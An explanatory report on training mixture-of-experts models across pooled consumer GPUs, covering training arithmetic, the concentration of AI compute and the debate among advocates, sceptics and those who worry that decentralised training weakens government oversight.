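# Training and running mixture-of-experts models on pooled consumer GPUs, and whether this could counter the concentration of AI computing power

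## How large models are trained, and what mixture-of-experts and decentralisation mean

Pooled training means training a single AI model on many separately owned computers that exchange data over the public internet. It attracts interest partly because a handful of companies own most of the computing power behind the most capable models. Some proposals would use the graphics cards (GPUs) that people already have at home. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that consumer GPUs and scattered clusters hold a great deal of computing power that mainstream training software does not use. They propose using it for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, a kind of neural network that divides into parts. Whether this is plausible depends largely on how a training run uses arithmetic, memory and network links.

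### What happens in a training run

A language model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. Pretraining, the first stage of training, runs trillions of tokens through the model and adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

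Training adjusts the weights in steps. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to large-scale training from the AI company Hugging Face, divides each step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimisation step. The forward pass runs a batch of text through the model layer by layer to produce predictions, and a single number, the loss, measures how wrong they were. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first to compute the gradient, which shows, for each weight, how quickly the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. The optimiser then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Recent runs use batches of roughly 4 to 60 million tokens. With batches of 60 million, a run on 15 trillion tokens takes about 250,000 steps, and each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

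Training takes far more memory than the weights alone. According to the guide, training with the usual mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers takes 2 bytes for each weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for the optimiser state. For the common optimiser Adam, that state is two running averages, one of past gradients and one of their squares. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 GB, more than the 80 GB of an H100 data-centre GPU. A home card with 32 GB could hold the training state of at most 2 billion parameters. These figures leave out the activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass stores for the backward pass.

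The arithmetic follows a simple rule. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 floating-point operations (FLOP). The backward pass costs twice as much. As How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives, each weight matrix needs two further multiplications of the same size: one yields the gradient for the weights, and the other yields the gradient for the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs in turn. Hence:

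training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) already used this estimate. The estimate leaves out the computation the attention mechanism uses to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weight model for computer code, adds a separate term for it. The omission is usually minor. How To Scale Your Model calculates that a model about 8,000 numbers wide would have to read some 64,000 tokens at a time before these comparisons took as much computation as everything else.

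### Experts and routers

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so its size and its cost per token rise together. MoE models loosen that tie. The basic idea dates from 1991, and Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, turned it into the sparse layer on which current designs build. Each layer of an ordinary language model has an attention block and a feed-forward block. An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward block with many separate ones, the experts, and adds a small learned component, the router. For a token that arrives as a list of numbers x, the layer computes

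MoE(x) = Σⱼ Gⱼ(x) Eⱼ(x)

where Eⱼ(x) is the output of expert j and Gⱼ(x) is the share that the router assigns to it. The router multiplies x by a small matrix to get one score per expert, keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to minus infinity. It then applies the softmax function, which turns scores into shares that add up to one. (The 2017 version also added random noise to the scores, to spread the work among experts.) An expert with a score of minus infinity gets a share of exactly zero, so there is no need to compute its output, and that is where the saving comes from.

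In a layer with four experts, a router that picks two per token might give one token scores of 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0. The router keeps experts 1 and 3, and softmax turns their scores of 2.0 and 1.0 into shares of 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 1 returns (4, 0) and expert 3 returns (2, 10), the layer's output is 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (2, 10), or about (3.5, 2.7). Experts 2 and 4 don't process this token, so it doesn't change their weights during training.

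If each expert has 1 million weights, the layer stores 4 million, but the token uses only 2 million, so training on that token takes about 12 million FLOP instead of 24 million. The rule for MoE models is therefore 6 FLOP per *active* parameter per token, as NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) states. Memory use does not fall in the same way, because the next token may well go to experts 2 and 4, so all four have to stay loaded, along with their gradients and optimiser state.

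Experts sit inside a model's layers. The router makes a fresh choice of experts for every token in every MoE layer, and the whole network learns together. This matters for pooling because it means that separate people could not train one expert for law and another for chemistry, then combine them later. The design gives a model more capacity. When Shazeer and colleagues compared models that used about the same amount of computation per token, the one with 4,096 experts reached a perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word) 24% lower than models without a choice of experts.

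This report uses DeepSeek-V3 as a running example because DeepSeek (2024), the Chinese company that built it, described its design and training in detail. The model has 671 billion total parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Some listings give a total of 685 billion because they include an extra module for predicting several tokens at once, according to NVIDIA. The model has 61 layers, and each token passes between them as a list of 7,168 numbers. The length of this list is the model's width. The first three layers have ordinary feed-forward blocks. Each of the other 58 has 256 routed experts, of which the router picks 8 per token, and one shared expert that processes every token.

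Nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's weights are in its experts. According to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025), an MoE layer holds 11.5 billion parameters, of which 11.3 billion are in its 257 experts, at 44 million each. Each token passes through nine experts, which together hold 396 million parameters, the same number as the plain feed-forward block in each of the first three layers. The model therefore needs about as much computation per token as a dense model of 37 billion parameters, but it needs memory for all 671 billion. At 16 bytes per parameter, its training state would take up 10.7 terabytes and fill 336 cards with 32 GB each, compared with 19 cards for the dense model.

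DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6-FLOP rule, this took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model of the same total size would have needed 18 times as much. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. That is about 57 days if all the GPUs ran throughout.

The leading open-weight models of 2026, those whose weights anyone can download, follow the same pattern on a larger scale. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked first among open-weight models on the Agent Arena leaderboard in November, is an MoE model with 2.8 trillion total and about 104 billion active parameters, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, has 975 billion parameters and uses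 41 billion per token, according to Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*. The ratio of total to active parameters has grown. In Pan and colleagues' table of open MoE models, Mixtral, from April 2024, stores fewer than four parameters for each active one. DeepSeek-V3 stores 18, and Kimi K3.1 Pro about 27. This is a mixed development for owners of small cards, because arithmetic per token has grown much more slowly than the memory needed to hold the model.

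### Three ways to divide the work

No single GPU can hold a model of this size, so every large training run splits the work across multiple GPUs. How engineers split it determines what data the GPUs must send over the network, and how often.

In data parallelism, every node has a full copy of the model and works on different text. At the end of each step, the nodes average their gradients so that all copies make the same change and stay identical. There are as many gradients as weights, so traffic grows with the size of the model. Ordinary data parallelism also does not help once the weights, gradients and optimiser state outgrow one GPU, according to *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026), which describes how the organisation Open Athena trained a 535-billion-parameter MoE model. A common variant spreads all three over many GPUs and gathers each layer's weights just before use,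 which saves memory but adds traffic.

Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers into consecutive stages and gives each node one stage. DeepSeek used 16 stages. Each node runs its own layers and sends the results, one list of numbers per token, to the next node. In the backward pass, the gradients of those results travel in the opposite direction. Nodes are idle for part of the time, because in the forward pass the later ones must wait for the first results to reach them and the earlier ones finish before the rest. Splitting the batch into small portions reduces this idle time but does not eliminate it.

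Expert parallelism is possible only in MoE models. Each node holds some of a layer's experts. The router picks experts for a token, the network carries the token's numbers to the nodes that hold them, and those nodes compute and send back their results for the weighted sum. DeepSeek spread the routed experts of each layer over 64 GPUs, four to a GPU. A token's numbers may therefore have to travel to up to eight GPUs and back in each of 58 layers, and the backward pass then repeats the exchange. An MoE model divides neatly into pieces that fit on small machines, but those machines have to exchange data constantly because each layer's calculation is split among them.

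### Consumer and data-centre GPUs

The table compares Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a top-end gaming card from January 2025, with its B200 data-centre GPU. The B200's memory and link speeds come from Wojdyla's figures for Open Athena's machines. The other figures are Nvidia's specifications, the gaming card's list price at launch, and a price range that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in March 2024 for chips of the B200's generation.

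| | RTX 5090 (consumer) | B200 (data centre) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB | 185 GiB |
| Arithmetic speed (16-bit) | about 210 trillion FLOP/s | about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s |
| Link to other GPUs | no dedicated link; about 64 GB/s through the computer's own slot | 900 GB/s within a rack; 50 GB/s between racks |
| Price | $1,999 | $30,000 to $40,000 |
| Maximum power | 575 W | 1,000 W |

At these prices, an RTX 5090 provides roughly one and a half times as much arithmetic per dollar as a B200 and nearly three times as much memory, though shops have often charged well above the list price and neither figure includes the rest of the machine. The B200, however, does about six times as much arithmetic per watt. The two differ most in how fast they can send data to other machines. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second moves 0.0125 GB/s, one four-thousandth of what a B200 can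 send to another rack. A single RTX 5090 running at its full rated speed would need about 500 years to perform the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, even if the model fitted in its memory.

### What "decentralised" can refer to

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, say that policy debates conflate two developments. They propose "distributed" for training that one organisation coordinates across several distant sites, and "decentralised" for training on computing power that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. This distinction is useful, but community computing power can mean a home gaming PC or a rack of H100s in a rented hall, and the table above suggests that these have little in common. Three arrangements therefore need separate names.

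Home machines are computers that individuals own, with one or perhaps a few consumer GPUs and a household internet connection. Their owners may switch them off at any moment. Most people picture these machines when they hear that the public could train its own AI.

Pooled training can also mean joining small data centres over the internet. Each node is then a server or a whole cluster of data-centre GPUs with fast internal links, and only the traffic between nodes crosses the public network. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, this way across several continents, using H100 servers that synchronised about once every 38 minutes. Because this arrangement differs from pooling home machines, success with one is weak evidence about the other.

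In multi-site training, one company trains a model across its own distant data centres, which it links with fast dedicated lines. Kryś and colleagues name OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples and expect more, because a single site can rarely supply enough electricity for the largest training runs.

In the other two arrangements, too, the location of the machines does not by itself determine who has control. A start-up can decide what thousands of volunteers' machines train, and in 2025 Kryś and colleagues found no training protocol that fully eliminated central coordination. The technical question is whether home machines, alone or together with small data centres, can train or run MoE models good enough to compete with those of the largest companies, and the political question is whether control over AI would then be more widely shared.

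## How concentrated AI computing power is and why that matters

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that uses company disclosures, sales figures and analysts' reports to work out who has bought which chips. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which its *AI Chip Owners* defines as the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divided by the figure for an H100.

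Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google owned about a quarter of them and Meta about a tenth. The count covers data-centre chips but not gaming cards, so the five companies' share of all the hardware that could in principle run AI is lower than 71%. The count does not show how much of the other hardware is usable.

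### Four levels of concentration

AI computing power is concentrated at four levels: chip design and manufacture, data centre ownership, the developers that use the chips, and the countries where the chips are located. Pooling home machines would affect some of these levels more than others.

Chip design and manufacture are the most concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia designed the chips that provide over 60% of total AI computing power, and that Google and Amazon designed much of the rest. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15.0 billion in the year to January 2023 to $115.3 billion in the year to January 2025, and the company has disclosed that its top four or five customers bring in about half of it. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, according to a report on a Taiwanese news site (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Epoch AI's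 *Geopolitics of AI* puts the 2026 output of Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. Pooling home machines would do little to reduce this concentration, since the RTX 5090 is also an Nvidia product.

The developers of the most capable models often do not own the chips they use. The table gives the estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), in millions of H100-equivalents.

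| Developer | Computing power used | 90% range | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | its parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | its own data centres |

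These add up to about 6.1 million. Some chips sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running, so Epoch AI puts the working total at roughly 16 million, or 12 million if installation takes longer. The five developers therefore used between 38% and 51% of the working total, and Epoch thinks they probably used less than half. The rest went to things like recommending posts and advertisements, smaller developers' models, and AI for images or biology.

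That may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the working total, and their computing power has been growing faster than the world's. The same article gives an example in which two companies start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples. Their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. The example is not a forecast, because the chip industry might not be able to supply them at that rate.

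The United States has received 72% of AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. 何 gives an American share of 78% for the first half of 2026, and notes that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, though they are slower on average. China's share is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate equal to about a third of the country's total.

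These national figures show where chips end up and the 71% shows who owns them, but neither shows who controls them. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between location and ownership across the whole supply chain. Swiss companies hold nine of the positions it tracks, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam. A government may have little influence over a foreign company's data centre within its borders, or over its own company's data centre abroad.

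### Size, growth and cost

Amazon runs the largest AI data centre by power, at New Carlisle, Indiana, for Anthropic. It can supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts (MW), according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows with 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Many of Epoch AI's estimates are based on satellite images and permits, and about one in five is probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4. About 1.8 million RTX 5090s at full power would draw as much as New Carlisle's computers can.

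Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle cost about $35 billion and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. Colossus 2 draws less electricity but probably has more computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch elsewhere calls 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. This implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million. Epoch AI (2026) expects it to reach 1.8 million, at a total cost of $58 billion. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should overtake both in electrical power, with 2,263 MW in 2028.

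Ownership of AI chips is concentrated, but the chips themselves are spread across many buildings, and no single one dominates. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites, which together hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total stock of chips grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a pool of home machines that doubled in size every year would still make up a shrinking share of the total.

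The largest training run with a public compute estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, may have cost roughly $850 million. Developers rarely publish such costs, so this figure is calculated from the computing power used and the price of GPU time. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 150 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. If the GPUs worked at the same rate as DeepSeek's, that comes to about 420 million GPU-hours. Epoch AI also cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its computing power grew from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI therefore paid around $2 per H100-hour. The estimate for Grok 4 could easily be off by a factor of two, since it assumes that xAI used its chips no better than DeepSeek did.

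The final training run also accounts for only part of the computing power a developer uses. According to Epoch AI, most of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold per year since 2020, so today's are probably bigger than Grok 4's, though there is little public data on the most recent ones.

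### Why concentration might be harmful

One worry is market power. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent chips to them, also develop their own models. A cloud company could raise prices or give its own models priority for scarce chips. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year.

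That deal can support either side of the argument. It shows how much a leading developer can depend on a competitor for chips, but also that the competitor chose to rent them out rather than withhold them. OpenAI has also added Amazon and Google as suppliers. Small companies are more exposed because they cannot sign contracts worth billions and have to pay the going rate, which rose about 30% in early 2026.

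The political worry is that whoever controls the largest clusters has a great deal of say over which models exist, who may use them and on what terms, though the public did not choose them. Governments have their own version of this concern. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. More data centres in democratic countries would serve that aim, but the same five companies could own them all. American export controls already affect how much computing power other countries get, as 何 points out, so a single government holds part of the power over AI.

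Universities and poorer countries largely lack access to large-scale AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that academia and governments hold a shrinking share of the world's AI supercomputers, and that even the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan have marginal roles. No ordinary university could pay $850 million for one training run. Academics can study a finished model if its weights are public, but they cannot repeat the training to see what caused a particular behaviour. For governments, planning is part of the problem. Liu and Turobov compared 117 policy documents with the supply chain and found that national strategies tend to name the visible end products, such as language models, and miss the materials, packaging and networking equipment behind them.

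The last worry is that one accident or conflict could interrupt supply for everyone. Besides its role in packaging, Taiwan has 70% of the world market in semiconductor manufacturing, according to a report by the insurer Allianz Trade, summarised in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. China has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to Ruberry (2026), *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*. Home machines have a modest advantage, since cards that people already own would keep working if deliveries stopped, but they would not get any faster, and nobody could replace the ones that broke.

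### The case for concentration

Large data centres do the same work for less money, because their chips use less electricity than gaming cards and fast links let thousands of chips act almost as one machine. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) predicts that the leading companies will not train over the public internet, because they can afford to build something more efficient. To the extent that concentration results from lower costs, spreading the same work over many small machines would use more electricity and cost more without producing a better model. This argument is strong for training, where the machines have to exchange so much data. It does not explain why so few companies should own the efficient data centres, which several universities or governments could build together if they had the money.

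The other argument is about safety. Epoch AI observes that governments can regulate the most capable models relatively easily while it makes economic sense for only a handful of the biggest companies to train them. An inspector can visit five developers but not a hundred thousand homes. Concentration in the supply chain also helps. 何 explains that Epoch can follow chips through customs records because nearly all of them pass through Taiwan, a bottleneck that makes supply fragile but also makes the chips easier to count.

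This is a serious argument that rules would be easier to enforce, but governments may not adopt good ones, and companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year are well placed to lobby against them. People who accept every figure above can still disagree about how much weight the argument deserves, depending on whether they worry more that a few powerful organisations will misuse AI or make a grave mistake with it, or that many less visible ones will.

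### What "countering concentration" could mean

Proposals to counter concentration can have at least three different aims, and pooled hardware could achieve one without the others.

The most modest is access to models. People have it if they can use a capable model without a particular company's continued permission, so that they could carry on with something comparable if their provider raised its prices or closed their account. Open-weight models largely provide this, as long as users can find enough hardware to run them. Access doesn't give users any influence over what the model learned.

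A more demanding aim is for groups outside the large companies to be able to train a useful model from scratch, choosing their own data, languages and purposes. The model does not have to be the best in the world. DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, is a reasonable yardstick for a large general-purpose model, and a group with a narrower purpose could manage with much less computation.

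The most ambitious aim is a real share in decisions about the most capable models. Judging by the Grok 4 figure, this takes at least 150 times as much arithmetic as DeepSeek-V3, and the requirement has been rising about fivefold a year. A pool that caught up would have to keep growing at that rate to stay at the frontier. Its members would also need a real say in how it is run, or it would only add one more powerful organisation to the existing few.

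## Three views of what pooled consumer hardware could do

People who have studied pooled training disagree about which of these aims it could serve. Advocates, many of whom run or invest in start-ups that build it, think a large enough pool could train models at least as good as any company's. Sceptics expect it to produce some useful models but think companies with their own data centres will stay ahead. Others care less about who is ahead and worry that pooled training will work well enough for someone to build a dangerous model that no government notices or can stop. Some writers hold parts of more than one view.

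### The advocates

The argument that MoE models suit home computers goes back to Max Ryabinin, then at the Russian technology company Yandex, and the independent researcher Anton Gusev. In *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (2020), they pointed out that the cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-3 cost over $250 million. The same money would buy 100,000 desktop computers at $2,500 each, with far more raw computing power in total. A researcher would not have to buy them, because volunteers already own such machines and sometimes lend them. In January 2019 Folding@home, a project in which people's idle computers simulate how proteins fold, reported nearly the same speed as that year's fastest supercomputer.

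Protein simulations divide into separate jobs, so each volunteer's computer only has to send back a result, but training requires computers to exchange data constantly. Ryabinin and Gusev therefore looked for a kind of model that could tolerate slow and unreliable machines, and chose MoE. Each computer would hold as many experts as fitted in its memory, and if one dropped out, the layer could still use the other experts the router had picked. They planned for up to a million computers and expected 5 to 20% of them to fail at least once a day. They wanted researchers to be able to train at a scale that only large corporations could afford. They acknowledged that a project on pandemics would attract more volunteers than one on soil science.

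Alexander Long runs Pluralis Research, a start-up that trains models on pooled hardware. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, answers four common objections. He accepts that standard training methods would run very slowly on home connections, but says this is only because they were designed for the fast links inside data centres. Researchers had already used a form of pipeline parallelism to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model over 200-megabit connections at about half the normal speed, and Long thinks heavy compression can make the remaining loss negligible. He also points out that one layer of Llama 3 70B, a large dense model from Meta, takes up only about 2 GB of memory. Training that layer needs roughly eight times as much, for the gradients and optimiser state, which would still fit on a 32 GB card.

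Long argues that home machines save money because they don't need special cooling, which he puts at about 40% of a data centre's operating expenses, and because they can use cheap surplus electricity. But he also thinks the cost of training won't decide who wins, because users move to the best model. A network could spend more than a company on training and still earn it back if its larger pool produced a better model. The last objection is that nobody would join a pool too small to produce anything. Long replies that a small pool can make narrow but useful models, such as one that turns sketches into diagrams, and grow from there.

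Even so, Long does not think volunteers will be enough. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) compares Folding@home's peak of 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024, which by his figures would be nearly 300 times as fast. Bitcoin, by contrast, pays people to run the computers that secure it. In 2022 those computers drew about 17 gigawatts on average, roughly 70 times as much as Meta's H100s would. Long concludes that a pool can outgrow the largest companies only if it pays its contributors.

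He proposes giving contributors ownership of the model. They would receive credentials in proportion to the computing they provided, and could use these to run the model or sell access to it. This works only if nobody can copy the finished weights and serve the model more cheaply from a data centre, so each participant would hold only a piece of the model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues) describes a way to make the pieces incompatible, so that participants cannot assemble a full copy. The contributors would decide together how to change the model, and everyone could see what data and methods went into it. A small country that today can only use models designed by others could get a say by contributing computing power.

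Such a model would not be open-weight, since nobody could download it. Long (2025), in *A Third Path*, accepts this as the one compromise, and argues that today's open-weight models are not really open either. Outsiders cannot see Llama's training data or help build the next version, and they depend on a rich company's willingness to give the weights away. Pluralis has a commercial interest in this approach, having raised $7.6 million in a first round led by the venture firms USV and CoinFund. It has also carried out its own runs, most recently a test with a 13-billion-parameter model in September 2026. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, its runs combine consumer GPUs in homes with machines from cloud providers and small commercial operators.

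Gensyn, another start-up, makes the fullest comparison with volunteer science. Its *GPT@home* traces the idea from SETI@home, in which more than 5 million people let their computers search radio signals for evidence of extraterrestrial life, to the volunteers who have trained strong programs for Go and chess. The company concedes that Folding@home at its peak had less than half the computing power of the cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-4. It attributes the gap to money, because volunteers pay for their own electricity and get nothing back. Besides Bitcoin, Gensyn points to Ethereum, a digital currency that once paid the owners of several million GPUs. Ethereum is the closer precedent because Bitcoin's machines, unlike GPUs, do no floating-point arithmetic.

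Gensyn is building a network of this kind, so it too would profit if the argument proved right, but it acknowledged that nobody yet had a method for automatically dividing a model well among unequal machines that join and leave the network. A network that pays for work must also check it, which is hard when different devices give slightly different answers to the same calculation. Kryś and colleagues estimate that Gensyn had raised $43 million by mid-2025, out of about $145 million raised by the most prominent start-ups in the field.

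Jake Brukhman, the founder of CoinFund, makes the most confident recent case for pooled training. In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an essay on the website Fair Observer, he says that critics first called it impossible, then too expensive, then too small to matter, and that events have refuted each claim. He cites an 8-billion-parameter model that Pluralis trained on thousands of GPUs, some of them gaming cards, and a 72-billion-parameter model, Covenant-72B, that participants trained on independently owned computers. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run meant to be open to anyone, whereas earlier runs had admitted only approved participants.

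Brukhman also argues that companies may stop giving away open models, because the models are extremely expensive to build and cost almost nothing to copy. He sees an early sign of this in Alibaba's three closed releases in a row. A network that pays its contributors would not need a company willing to lose money. He also expects much of the demand to be for specialised models, in fields such as biology or mathematics, which need less computing power. He says a government can seize a data centre or impose sanctions on it, but cannot do that to millions of laptops. The essay discloses that CoinFund invests in decentralised AI companies, but does not mention that Pluralis, its first example, is one of them.

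Some advocates make narrower claims. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that if developers can break training into tasks that suit consumer machines, networks of small actors can train capable models, and scarce computing power will no longer be a bottleneck. Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen, in an October 2026 report for the Decentralization Research Center, drew on 36 interviews and found that alternatives to concentrated AI do not have to match the best models to be worthwhile. In their account, working alternatives exist for everything except chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training.

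### The sceptics

Epoch AI makes the main sceptical case. After looking at more than 100 papers, it concluded that slow connections need not rule out training on the scale of today's largest runs, provided that nodes synchronise rarely and compress what they send, but it questions whether anyone will gather enough hardware. In December 2025 it found that the largest pooled runs had used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest company runs, and it thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade. The techniques that save traffic also reduce quality slightly, so a pool that matched a company's computing power would still produce a somewhat worse model. Brukhman uses Epoch's own growth rates when he says that pooled training is closing the gap four times as fast as data centres are growing, but he and Epoch disagree about how long that growth can last.

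The other main argument is that a company able to build data centres will always train more cheaply. It has fast links and more efficient chips, and it does not have to check for cheats or plan for owners who switch off their machines. Kryś and colleagues point out that the company can also use any better method invented for pooled training. At full rated speed, RTX 5090s would need about 2.5 gigawatt-hours of electricity for the arithmetic that went into DeepSeek-V3, while B200s would need about 0.4. Advocates rightly answer that people have already paid for their gaming cards, but the owners still have to pay for the power.

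Large companies might gain more from the new methods than anyone else. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how one company could link its own sites with 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable and draw over 10 gigawatts in total, enough for a training run about 100 times the size of Grok 4's.

Some sceptics doubt that the technical problem can be solved. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, the Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil calls it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers. Each connection adds a small delay, longer routes have more connections, and the amount of data grows with each generation of models. The article presents training across several small data centres as more promising.

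Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote about Covenant-72B in his newsletter, *ImportAI 449*, in March 2026. He reported that about 20 participants contributed eight B200s each. That makes around 160 data-centre GPUs, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a modern frontier model, and the resulting model performed about as well as one Meta had released in 2023. Clark still thinks the technique could move power from a few companies to a larger group, but only if it catches up with the frontier. Otherwise, he can imagine that many of the models on people's own devices will come from pooled training, while the largest ones stay in company data centres. Clark is not a neutral observer either, since Anthropic's business depends on such data centres.

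### Those who fear the loss of oversight

Clark has also expressed the worry about oversight. In July 2024 he wrote in his newsletter (Import AI, 2024) that a government can control one big data centre but will find it much harder to control hundreds of servers working together over long distances. That December, after Prime Intellect had finished INTELLECT-1, he added that many AI policies assume the best models will come from "centralized blobs of compute".

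Kryś and colleagues break this down into several risks. More people could obtain dangerous capabilities. A developer could also divide a large run among several cloud companies, so that none of them saw enough to report it. The risk most specific to pooling is that a model could be hard to shut down. Anyone can copy an open-weight model today, but running it for many users still takes specialised hardware, usually in large clusters that a government can find. A network of equal participants might train and run a model without any central site where a government could intervene. Kryś and colleagues think pooled training could also spread power more widely and make use of private data that owners would not hand to a company. They add that governments may not need to act if pooled models stay far enough behind.

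Long describes the shutdown problem more starkly than most critics do, and calls it the main risk of his own proposal. A few people can cut the power to a company's data centre, but a pooled model keeps running as long as enough participants stay online to hold all its pieces, and the more it earns, the less they will want to leave. Outsiders might sabotage a dangerous training run by joining it and sending bad gradients, but a network with perfect checks would reject the gradients. Long still believes shared ownership would reduce the overall danger, because rival companies would have less reason to race and no single participant could strip out a model's safeguards.

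More recent work treats the loss of oversight as a practical problem for regulators. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that developers could get round legal thresholds for training compute, though at a higher cost than in a single data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to detect the largest runs within a decade if these methods keep improving. *Beyond Training* (2026) raises the same concern about running finished models, because many small installations could together do as much work as one large one without any of them attracting attention.

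Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who also study how governments could regulate computing power, told Transformer that the fears are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough hardware for a frontier model, however they distribute it, and a government can keep track of that many. Reinforcement learning may be an exception, according to the article. This later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, requires less communication between chips and could become a larger part of training overall.

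### Where the views part

Nobody in this debate claims that standard methods would work over home connections. The dispute over traffic is about how much quality a model keeps under heavy compression and infrequent synchronisation, and whether this holds for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The strongest evidence for advocates would be a very large model, trained mainly over household connections, that performed nearly as well as one trained in a data centre with the same amount of computation. If quality kept falling as more nodes joined, that would support the sceptics.

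Whether pooling works and whether experts help are separate questions. Ryabinin and Gusev chose MoE because a layer can do without a missing expert, but Covenant-72B is a dense model. A useful test would be to train an MoE model and a dense model to the same quality on the same home machines. If the dense model trained just as fast, pooling might still be viable, but there would be no special reason to use experts.

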